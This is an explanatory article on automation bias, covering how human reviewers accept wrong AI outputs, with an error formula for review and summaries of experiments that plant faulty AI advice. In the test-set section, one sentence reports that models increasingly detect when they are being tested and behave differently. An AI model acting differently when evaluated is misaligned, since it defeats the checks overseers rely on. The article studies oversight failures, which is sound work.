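# Uncritical Acceptance of AI Outputs by Human Reviewers, and How the Errors Spread

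## What a human check does, and when it reduces error

Organisations that use artificial intelligence to help decide about people, money or safety usually have a person, the human reviewer, check the system's output before anyone acts on it. Engineers often call this arrangement "human in the loop". For example, a radiologist reads a scan that software has already marked up, a caseworker sees a risk score before choosing whether to open an investigation, and a programmer approves code that a language model wrote. Managers and regulators rely heavily on the arrangement because they expect the reviewer to notice the software's errors.

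Human reviewers often do not notice an automated system's errors. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated output and discount evidence that contradicts it. It leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on a wrong output, as when a pilot shuts down the left engine because a warning system identified it, although the gauges show that the fault is in the right one. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist passes over a tumour that the software left unmarked. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, use much the same definitions and conclude from case studies of cars, airliners and missile batteries that a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident.

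A reviewer can catch an error in an AI output only with independent evidence, meaning information about the case that does not derive from that output. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) includes such evidence in its concept of automation bias. A pilot who follows a bad instruction shows the bias only if contrary evidence, such as instrument readings, is available. The paper calls the bias weak when the operator never looks at the contrary evidence and strong when the operator looks and follows the machine anyway. Its example of how harmful deference can be comes from the 2003 Iraq war, when US Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The operators had accepted the system's threat classification although they had seen that some of its displays were wrong.

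The condition also excludes some failures from automation bias. Reports from the Gaza war describe Israeli analysts who approved targets from an AI system called Lavender after spending a few seconds on each. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the analysts had no time to verify anything, the fault lies in how the organisation used the system, not in automation bias. Training reviewers to be more sceptical does not help if they have no time to check an output and no second source to check it against.

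### Origins in the control room and the cockpit

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial process control, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a plant because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator whatever they could not automate, including watching the automation. She doubted that people could do this job. After about half an hour, even a motivated person cannot keep effective attention on a display where very little happens. She called the task impossible when the computer makes the decisions because human judgement is not good enough, since the operator then has no standard for telling a good decision from a bad one.

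Experiments on pilots followed within a decade. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) put crews through a simulated engine shutdown with either a traditional paper checklist or one of two electronic ones. Later writers repeat its result for an engine fire in which the automated checklist advised shutting down the wrong engine. As Jovchevski and colleagues retell it, 75% of the pilots complied, while 25% made the same error with a traditional checklist. The 25% figure matters as much as the 75%, because those pilots erred with no automation to mislead them. Mosier and colleagues concluded that crews are discouraged from gathering information when a checklist encourages them to read the aircraft's state from it instead of from the aircraft's own systems. *Automation Bias*, a later study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues of pilots of highly automated aircraft, described the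 mechanism as a shortcut in which the automated cue replaces looking and thinking.

*Automation*, the psychologist Linda Skitka's final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, contains the most useful early numbers. Eighty undergraduates flew eight simulated legs of a little over eight minutes each, steering with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could err but the gauges and map never did, so every participant had fully reliable evidence on the screen that didn't depend on the aid.

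The aid failed to alert participants to six of 100 events. Participants who had the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, compared with 0.18 for participants without it. On six other events, the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted, and participants followed it 3.92 times on average. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong directives, and only one person followed none. People can apparently follow an aid even when they underestimate its reliability, since these participants put it at about 82% when it was 94% on each measure.

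The aided group still answered more of the 100 events correctly than the unaided group, 88.67 against 83.68.

### The evidence on current AI systems

Research on modern AI has produced similar findings, though it is newer and has more gaps. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis written with guidance from more than 100 experts, finds that automation bias persists with new AI tools in fields including medical diagnosis, and that evidence of it in work with generative AI has grown since the previous edition. It highlights a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants worked on an AI-assisted annotation task. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI.

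Bengio and colleagues also cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to find tumours unaided had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. A single study settles little, but if the effect holds up, it is a problem for any review process. The reviewer's own skill is often the only independent evidence available, and working with the AI would weaken that skill.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experimental studies with a total of 19,774 participants. Romeo and Conti are cautious about remedies, since several of those proposed, such as holding people more accountable for their decisions, come from older kinds of automation, and the benefit varies by task, user and setting. Research does suggest that slow, deliberate thinking counteracts the pull of the first suggestion. One way to prompt this is cognitive forcing,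 which makes the reviewer commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's output. Explanations from the AI seem to be a weaker remedy, because they may make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to make their decisions more accurate. Earlier reviews that Romeo and Conti draw on found that people were more likely to trust an output too much when it was harder to verify.

### When review lowers the error rate

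Suppose that an AI system answers a yes/no question and that a reviewer may let each answer stand or reverse it. Three quantities settle how often the final answer is wrong. The AI's error rate, *e*, is the share of its answers that are wrong. The catch rate, *d*, is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer corrects. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of right answers that the reviewer wrongly changes. Some of the AI's errors survive review, a share *e*(1 − *d*) of all cases, and the reviewer adds new ones, a share (1 − *e*)*f*. Together:

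final error = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

If an AI gets 5% of 10,000 cases wrong, it makes 500 errors. A reviewer who catches 60% of them corrects 300 and leaves 200. If the reviewer also wrongly reverses 2% of the AI's 9,500 right answers, that adds 190 errors, for a total of 390, or 3.9% of cases. Review then reduces errors by 22%, even though the reviewer catches 60% of the AI's mistakes. With a catch rate of 30%, the reviewer would leave 350 errors and add the same 190, for an error rate of 5.4%, which is higher than the 5% without review.

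Review lowers the error only when *d* exceeds *f*(1 − *e*)/*e*. With the false override rate held at 2%, the required catch rate climbs steeply as the AI improves:

| AI error rate | Review lowers the error if the catch rate is above |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 38% |
| 3% | 65% |
| 2% | 98% |
| 1% | no catch rate is high enough |

In the last row, the AI errs in 1% of cases. The reviewer catches every error but also changes about 2% of the AI's correct outputs from right to wrong, so the final result has almost twice as many errors as the AI made alone.

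Skitka's flight task provides the data to calculate all three quantities. The aid was wrong or silent on 12 events in 100. Participants recovered 5.64 of those 12 on average, a catch rate of 47%. They got 83.03 of the other 88 right, which corresponds to a false override rate of 5.6%, although some of these "overrides" were probably just slow responses to a correct prompt. The formula then gives a final error of 11.3%. Someone who had followed the aid exactly and looked at nothing else would have been wrong 12% of the time. The participants' vigilance, backed by instruments that they knew to be perfect, therefore reduced errors by only about two-thirds of one event in a hundred. People tend to confuse whether an aid improves on an unaided human, which it clearly did here, with whether the human improves on the aid, which barely happened.

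False overrides get much less attention than missed errors. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, the habit of discounting an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms human judgement. Kahn and colleagues include a naval case involving the AEGIS combat system, in which a bias against the automation caused the harm. A campaign to make reviewers more suspicious could easily raise both *d* and *f*, and under the formula the added false overrides may outweigh the extra errors caught.

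The most serious omission from this simple formula is that some errors do more harm than others. Missing a tumour is worse than ordering an unnecessary second scan. With an AI error rate of 1%, a catch rate of 60% and a false override rate of 2%, the reviewer of 10,000 cases corrects 60 wrong answers and spoils 198 right ones, a net increase of 138 errors. The review is still worthwhile if each correction prevents more than 3.3 times the harm that each spoiled answer causes, and in medicine it may prevent far more than that.

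The formula also assumes only two possible answers, but a reviewer who rejects a wrong paragraph of text may well replace it with a different wrong paragraph. It ignores the reviewer's wages and treats every case alike, although an organisation could send only the doubtful ones to review. If the same AI, with its 100 errors in 10,000 cases, could pick out 1,000 cases that contain 50 of those errors, the error rate in that group would be 5%. That is high enough for the reviewer with a 60% catch rate to reduce errors, and reviewing only those cases would bring the total down from 100 to 89. Real systems may not be able to sort their own cases that well.

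### Rare errors are harder to catch

The analysis so far assumes that the catch rate stays constant as the AI's error rate changes. But the catch rate probably falls as the AI gets better, and the best evidence for this comes from experiments that didn't involve AI.

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of baggage. They varied the base rate, the share of images that contained a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The tools were no harder to see when they were rare. Someone who has correctly answered "nothing there" dozens of times in a row gives up the search sooner and wants stronger evidence before giving a different answer.

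Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) challenged this finding in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. When they let people take back a hasty answer, most of the extra misses disappeared, which suggested that the errors were in responding rather than in seeing. But Wolfe and colleagues found the effect very robust in a longer series of experiments the same year, and response slips can't easily explain the results of a study in a working hospital. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a screening service's ordinary workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer.

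An AI error is a rare target of this kind, and it becomes rarer as the system improves. Romeo and Conti report from earlier reviews that higher accuracy also makes users more trusting and less inclined to examine the system's output. Someone reviewing a system that errs once in a hundred cases is therefore working under the conditions in the hardest row of the table above, and probably also catches a smaller share of the errors.

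A drop in false alarms partly offsets this effect. The longer series of experiments by Wolfe and colleagues traced the effect to people demanding more evidence, with no loss in their ability to see the target. People who demand more evidence also raise fewer false alarms, so for a reviewer *f* would fall along with *d*. The same series found one remedy that worked, short bursts of retraining in which targets were common and people learned at once whether they had been right. An organisation could copy it by planting known errors in the review queue, though it would need a way to ensure that they never reach a customer or a patient.

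### Adding a second reviewer

A second check can make up for a weak first one, but it helps less if the second reviewer relies on the first. Suppose two reviewers each catch 60% of the AI's errors. If they work independently, the first misses 40% of the errors and the second misses 40% of those, so 16% get through. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and takes it as a reason not to look, then in the extreme case the second check catches nothing and 40% get through. In intermediate cases, the result depends on how often the second reviewer misses an error that the first has already missed. If that happens 70% of the time, 28% of the original errors get through.

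Two checkers' errors are correlated when they tend to fall on the same cases. Some correlation is almost unavoidable, because hard cases are hard for everybody. Two reviewers from the same department have also had the same training and read the same file. If the AI's output shaped that file, both have read the output twice, once in the file and once as the answer they are checking. Even when the reviewers are fully independent, the second has fewer errors left to catch. In the earlier example, the first reviewer cut the error from 5% to 3.9%. An equally good second reviewer, who also changes 2% of the right answers to wrong ones, cuts it only to 3.5%.

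*Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and two colleagues, compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation had missed (errors of omission) and to follow its wrong directives (errors of commission). Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission.

Most organisations arrange their checks as a decision chain, in which each person or system acts on the result of the step before, rather than side by side. An error that passes the first step looks like an established fact at the second, often without the doubts or raw data that came with it. This happened in the British Post Office scandal, although the faulty accounting software was not AI. Its false shortfalls passed from the ledger to investigators, prosecutors and courts, and 736 sub-postmasters faced wrongful prosecution,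 according to Kahn and colleagues. People along the way preferred to believe that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft and fraud rather than that the software was wrong. Each further step increased confidence in the shortfalls but seems to have added very little new evidence.

### Three ways to misread an output

The discussion above assumes that the reviewer knows what the output means. Sometimes the output is a correct answer to a different question. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed into a mountain near Strasbourg. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) quotes an account in which the pilots appear to have wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The flight control unit was in another mode, where the setting "–33" commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft descended at almost exactly that rate until it hit the ground. Checking the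 number would not have helped anyone who had the units wrong. Three similar confusions recur with AI outputs.

One mistake is to treat a ranking as an identification. A system that searches a database for the closest match will return one even if the right person or document is missing, and the list will look the same as it would have otherwise. The police use face-recognition software that works this way, and an investigator who takes the first name on its list for the culprit is assuming something the search did not establish. Comparing the two photographs more closely is a weaker check than it appears. The software picked that candidate from a large collection because of the resemblance, so the resemblance is not independent evidence, as an alibi or a phone record would be.

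Another mistake is to read a score as a probability. A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of all the cases that score 0.9 turn out to be positive. Many scores are not calibrated and are useful only for ranking cases. A reviewer can also misread an accurate percentage by confusing the share of fraudulent claims that are flagged with the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent. If a fraud detector flags 95% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones, and 1% of claims are fraudulent, then out of 10,000 claims it flags 95 of the 100 fraudulent ones and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. A flagged claim therefore has about a 16% chance of being fraudulent. A reviewer who reads "95%" as the chance that this claimant cheated overestimates that chance about sixfold, and will give far too little weight to the innocent explanation in the file.

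The last mistake is to assume that a system's accuracy on a test set, the collection of cases on which the developers measured it, is its accuracy on the case at hand. An overall accuracy of 95% can mean 99% on the nine-tenths of cases that are easy and 59% on the tenth that are hard. If the easy cases skip review and the reviewer receives only the hard ones, the system is right on 59% of the cases the reviewer sees. Bengio and colleagues also warn that test conditions differ from real use to varying degrees, so evaluations fail to capture the risks of new domains and unfamiliar tasks, and that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently. To judge how far to trust the system on current cases, a reviewer needs to know how it did on recent real ones, which requires someone to have gone back and found out which of those it got wrong.

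## Experiments in which the AI's advice is deliberately wrong

Finding out which outputs of a working system were wrong takes time, and in some fields nobody ever does it. Experimenters avoid this problem by writing the wrong answers themselves. They give people a task along with advice that the experimenters know is right on some items and wrong on others, and count how often people follow it. These experiments normally end when the participant answers, so they measure whether people accept an error but not what happens to it afterwards. However, they let researchers change one condition at a time, such as the pay for a right answer or whether the AI explains its advice.

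### Mammograms with invented advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for recording how suspicious a mammogram looks. Beside each image, the radiologists saw a BI-RADS category that the researchers said came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen all the categories themselves, giving correct ones for the first 10 images and wrong ones for 12 of the remaining 40.

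Every group did far worse on the images with wrong advice. The last column gives each group's rough overall error, calculated by weighting its two results by the share of images with right advice (28 of 40) and wrong advice (12 of 40).

| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
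| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

Someone who copied every suggestion without looking at the images would have been wrong on 30% of them. The inexperienced radiologists did worse, because they accepted most of the wrong suggestions and also rejected about a fifth of the right ones. The very experienced radiologists did about one percentage point better than copying. The boundaries between BI-RADS categories aren't sharp, so some of these errors were probably disagreements over borderline images.

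These rates can't be assumed to hold in a screening clinic. Real software goes wrong on particular images, often odd or ambiguous ones. A radiologist may find those harder to judge, or may recognise a familiar kind of false alarm, and invented errors needn't resemble either. A clinic would also withdraw a system that was wrong on 30% of images. It is unclear how the high error rate affected the catch rate, because frequent errors give readers more chances to notice a problem, while the ten right answers at the start gave them a reason to relax. Since all 50 images came with advice, the 79.7% doesn't measure the inexperienced radiologists' unaided accuracy. Right advice presumably raised that figure and wrong advice lowered their accuracy on the other images, but the design can't show the size of each effect.

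Results from a real screening programme are much more favourable. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the MASAI trial, in which researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to the standard reading by two radiologists. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. If they had been overlooking many cancers that the software left unmarked, more cancers should have surfaced between screening rounds in the AI group. The rate was lower with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76 without, though the difference could be due to chance.

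Deferring to AI can do harm in individual cases even when average performance is good. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the median share of cancers that radiologists detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. The radiologists also spent less time looking at the cancers in those cases. These were errors of omission, made even though the mammogram, which was evidence independent of the AI, was on the screen in front of them.

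### Doctors with training in AI literacy

An obvious remedy is to teach people how AI systems fail. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues in Lahore, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o.

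Half of the physicians got the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six. Their protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), called for subtle errors that a trained doctor could still identify.

Three doctors who did not know which group an answer came from scored the reasoning on each case. Physicians with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those with the altered set. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with the altered set.

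These averages cover all six cases, though only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the loss on the altered ones was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who saw an error was probably even larger.

The trial can't show whether the course helped, because all 44 physicians had taken it. Untrained doctors might have done worse. There was also no group that worked without ChatGPT. The trial does show that doctors with 20 hours of instruction, including instruction in criticising AI output, were still vulnerable to errors they had the knowledge to catch. Sánchez includes the trial in a review that accepts only peer-reviewed studies as evidence, and cautions that single studies of this kind don't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

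The same team then tested giving doctors something to check the advice against. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, everyone's recommendations contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also received a nudge, which is a change in how a choice is presented that leaves people free to choose.

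The nudge combined a statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, meant to give physicians realistic expectations, with a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for the case at hand. The researchers derived the rating and colour from the average of three language models from different families. Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher. The confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be anything from slight to large.

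The case-specific signal probably contributed more to the gain than the benchmark average, which is the same for every case and so can't help a doctor identify the three with wrong recommendations. But the score combines all six cases, so the gain might have come from rejecting more of the wrong recommendations, accepting more of the right ones, or both. An organisation would need to know which before copying the idea.

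The errors were also easier for the traffic light to catch here than they would be in a hospital. The researchers inserted them by hand, so there was no particular reason for the other three models to make the same ones. When ChatGPT makes its own errors, models trained on similar text may well get the same case wrong, and the light would then be green. The signal's value depends on how correlated the models' errors are, which an experiment with planted errors can't measure.

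### Pay and feedback

Diagnostic cases are slow to write and score, which keeps medical trials small. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), used short puzzles instead and collected 9,593 answers from 1,372 participants. They adapted the puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer and a right one that takes a little thought. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

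Participants could open a chat with an AI assistant, and did so on more than half of the puzzles. Hidden instructions made the assistant give right answers to some puzzles and wrong answers to others. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than among people without the assistant when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when the assistant was wrong. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026) reports accuracy of about 46% for people working alone, 71% with right advice and 31% with wrong advice. Participants who used the assistant were also more confident, including after following its wrong advice.

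Press reports give different figures for how often people followed the wrong answers. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* quotes the paper's figure for the first experiment, which is 79.8% of the trials in which the participant had opened the chat. The comparable figure for right answers is 92.7%. Kyle Orland's Ars Technica article *“Cognitive surrender” leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* gives 73.2%, which covers all three experiments, including one in which half of the participants had special reasons to be careful.

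Participants followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time, and the difference between these rates is the better measure of how much they checked. A participant who worked through every puzzle before accepting an answer would follow nearly all of the correct advice and very little of the wrong advice. The actual difference was only 13 points, although a minute with pencil and paper would have been enough to find most of the errors.

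In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave tried to make people more careful by paying half of the 450 participants 20 cents for each right answer and telling them immediately whether they had been right. According to Dolan, the share of wrong advice that participants rejected rose from 20% to 42%, so they still accepted more than half of it.

This experiment combined pay and feedback, so it can't show which of them mattered. Feedback may well account for most of the effect, because it lets participants discover within seconds that the assistant's advice was wrong. A reviewer of benefit claims or scans may wait months for that information or never get it. In another experiment, Shaw and Nave limited participants to 30 seconds per puzzle. Accuracy fell overall, but right advice still raised it and wrong advice still lowered it, much as before.

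### Confidence and the answer "I don't know"

Besides accepting or reversing an output, a reviewer can admit that they can't tell, and then ask for more information or pass the case to someone better placed. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured how having an AI answer available affects whether people admit they don't know.

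Five experiments with 3,132 participants used six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The details were deliberately ones that are rarely written down, so the language model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time. Participants could always decline to answer. The table gives the share of questions they declined when they had no money at stake.

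| Experiment | How participants got the AI's answer | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request, live | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | On request, pre-recorded | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | On request, with a confidence rating afterwards | 17% | 1% |
| 3 | On request | 32% | 2% |
| 4 | Automatically | 35% | 1% |

The 17% in the second experiment may be low because people were asked to rate their confidence, which perhaps encouraged them to guess. The drop with AI is still about the same in every row, and it didn't matter whether people had asked for the advice or were shown it automatically.

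Participants with the AI attempted more questions and got fewer of them right. In the second experiment the share correct fell from 28% to 10%, so some participants must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out. Participants' average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 29.6 to 75.9.

Marcoccia and colleagues also paid some participants ten cents for each right answer, took away ten cents for each wrong one, and left their pay unchanged if they declined to answer. Under that rule, answering makes money on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. Participants with the AI rated their confidence at 73.5 on average, so answering made sense by their own estimates. But they were correct on 17% of the questions and declined only 2%, which works out to a loss of about 38 cents over six questions. Participants without the AI lost about 8 cents.

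The researchers had predicted that money would make people more willing to say "I don't know", and that the AI would weaken this effect. None of the three experiments that tested the prediction found that the AI weakened it. In the third, for example, pay raised the share of "I don't know" answers by similar amounts, from 32% to 41% without the AI and from 2% to 8% with it. Where participants could choose whether to see the advice, pay also made them ask for it slightly less often, 4.93 times out of six instead of 5.44 in the second experiment. Participants received no feedback in these experiments, so money alone seems to help somewhat.

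For people later in a decision chain, losing the "I don't know" answers may matter as much as getting wrong ones. A caseworker who writes that they are unsure gives a supervisor a reason to look again. If the caseworker instead accepts a wrong answer from an AI and feels 76% sure of it, the file will contain no such warning.

### Explanations that persuade

Developers often add explanations to AI output so that reviewers can judge the reasoning as well as the result. But a good explanation may make a wrong answer harder to reject, especially for someone with little other basis for judging it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment on this, which Orson Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, judged skin conditions with the help of an AI tool that explained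 its diagnosis in plain language.

The explanations raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. If the two figures are comparable, the AI must be right in more than about 62% of cases for the explanations to help laypeople on average. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing rationale. Medical students, who know some dermatology but have seen few patients, followed wrong advice more readily than physicians did.

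Xu attributes the difference to experts being able to compare an explanation with what they already know, while for novices the explanation becomes part of the evidence. But a fluent paragraph about why a mole is harmless comes from the same system as the verdict, so it can't independently confirm the verdict, even if it makes readers feel more confident that they have checked.

The physicians deferred more to the AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own view, and explanations made this effect particularly strong. Cognitive forcing is meant to prevent this kind of deference.

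Explanations don't seem to protect clinicians from a biased model's errors either. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who received predictions from a deliberately biased model were right 61.7% of the time. Adding explanations raised this to 63.9%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

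### Experience, and experts who resist

Experience protected reviewers in most of these studies, but to widely varying degrees. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography study still got more than half of the wrongly labelled images wrong. Experience gave much better protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery, in brain scans on which the AI had sometimes marked a harmless feature. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI's marks and 23.3% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage rests on only 30 readings, so the lack of change among the most experienced readers could easily have been luck.

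Pathologists show the same pattern, but less strongly. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. This design let the researchers count how often an expert changed a correct answer to a wrong one on the AI's advice. The rate was about 7%, close to the 6% to 11% that earlier studies found in other branches of medicine.

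This rate is far below the failure rates in the mammography study, mainly because it leaves out every case in which the expert would have been wrong without the AI's advice. It also comes from an experiment in which the AI improved the experts' performance overall.

More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, as did those who had been confident in their unaided estimates. But those who felt more confident while working with the AI relied on it more. Confidence is therefore a poor sign of whether a reviewer has checked the AI's output, since it may come from the reviewer's own knowledge or from the AI's agreement. Time pressure did not make reversals more common, but the resulting errors were larger.

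Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether experts are stricter with a machine than with a colleague. Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece saw a student's answer wrongly scored 5 out of 10 and read that either an AI grader or a human colleague had given the score. A checklist marked each of the answer's five parts as correct or incorrect, so anyone could work out the fair score, which was 8 for teachers who saw a harsh error and 2 for those who saw a lenient one.

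When the score was harsh, teachers corrected it less if it was labeled as an AI's than if it was labeled as a colleague's, and their final marks were 22% further from the fair mark. When the score was lenient, the label made no measurable difference, which shows that people's deference to machines depends on what the machines recommend. Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect in the harsh case to the teachers' belief that a strict AI grader was able and responsible.

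In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Dolan (2026) reports that the same teachers rated AI as less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague, and that most did not want to use it. The younger, better educated and more technically confident teachers deferred to it most. An organisation may therefore not get better checking by choosing reviewers who say they are wary of AI or good with it.

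The human label also controls for people's tendency to leave their colleagues' mistakes uncorrected. The Lahore trial and the mammography study had no such control. If the uncorrected error is 22% larger with the AI label, about four-fifths of it would have remained with a human label. Most of the failure in this experiment seems to come from starting with somebody else's number, and labeling that number as an AI's made it moderately worse.

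Stronger evidence of resistance comes from studies in which the advice was good. Medical Economics cites findings of algorithm aversion in roughly 75% of the studies on that topic, with the strongest effects among highly trained experts, including physicians. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave physicians access to GPT-4 for a set of diagnostic cases. According to Sánchez, these physicians scored 76%, compared with 74% for physicians using conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so most of what it could have contributed did not reach the physicians' final answers.

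This result is compatible with that of the Lahore trial, in which doctors readily accepted bad advice. People who can't easily tell a right recommendation from a wrong one will accept some of the wrong ones and reject some of the right ones, and only better evidence about the individual case reduces both kinds of mistake. Differences between the studies could also explain some of the contrast. For instance, the Lahore physicians had a finished recommendation for each case and had just taken a course on using such tools.

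### Whether deferring is rational

The participants in these experiments had probably used AI systems that were right most of the time, and nobody had told them that this one was set up to give wrong advice. Perhaps deferring to it was a sensible policy that failed only because the experimenters had made the advice wrong. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an account of Shaw and Nave's research, accepts that deferring may be entirely rational in well-defined tasks where AI is more accurate than human judgement.

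Shaw and Nave's results support this defence up to a point. An assistant that raises accuracy by 25 points when it is right and lowers it by 15 when it is wrong improves the average as long as it is right more than 37.5% of the time (15 ÷ (25 + 15) = 0.375). Their rigged assistant was right about half the time, so its users averaged around 51% correct, compared with 46% for people working alone.

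Second-guessing a good system can also do harm. In the first experiment, participants who opened the chat rejected about 20% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones. Suppose a reviewer had those rates and, as a generous assumption, corrected every wrong answer they rejected. By the error formula, their review would still add more errors than it removed if the AI was wrong in fewer than about 27% of cases. Most systems that an organisation would consider using are wrong less often than that, so such a reviewer would do better to accept every answer.

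Research on advice-taking offers a more exact standard. Psychologists calculate the weight that a person gives to advice as:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues note that this is generally the rational weight for well-meant advice that is independent of one's own estimate, and that people typically move only about 30% of the way towards the advice. In their statistical model, the AI's estimate influenced the final answers nearly as much as the pathologists' own. By that standard, the pathologists used the AI about as they should have, and they gave up some correct judgements by following a policy that made them more accurate overall.

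Marcoccia and colleagues designed their film questions to exclude this defence. They argue that deferring to a tool that is almost always wrong can't be an efficient division of labour, so the behaviour must reflect a pull towards AI answers in themselves. This argument is weaker than they suggest, because participants received no feedback and nobody told them which model they were using. Several leading models that the team tried got most of the same questions right fairly often, so anyone used to those models had some grounds for trust. Even the average confidence of 76 is about what one would expect from people who believe the assistant is right three times in four. The experiments show that deference led to errors, but whether it was unreasonable depends on what participants had reason to believe. The team also acknowledges that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" disappears to the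 same extent when the AI is usually right.

The defence is much weaker where checking is easy. The Greek teachers had a checklist that settled the fair score. When four of the five parts of an answer are marked correct, a grader's good record is no reason to leave the student on 5 out of 10. The undergraduates in Skitka's flight task likewise had instruments they knew to be perfect. Shaw and Nave's puzzles take somewhat more effort to check, but the rise in rejected errors from 20% to 42% suggests that many participants could have caught more errors from the start and had not thought it worth the effort.

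Saving effort is rational when little depends on the answer, as was true for most of these participants. It may be just as rational for a reviewer at work, even when it is bad for the people whose cases they review. A caseworker who approves a wrong output after ten seconds saves several minutes, and the consequences of the error fall on a claimant or patient whom the caseworker may never meet.

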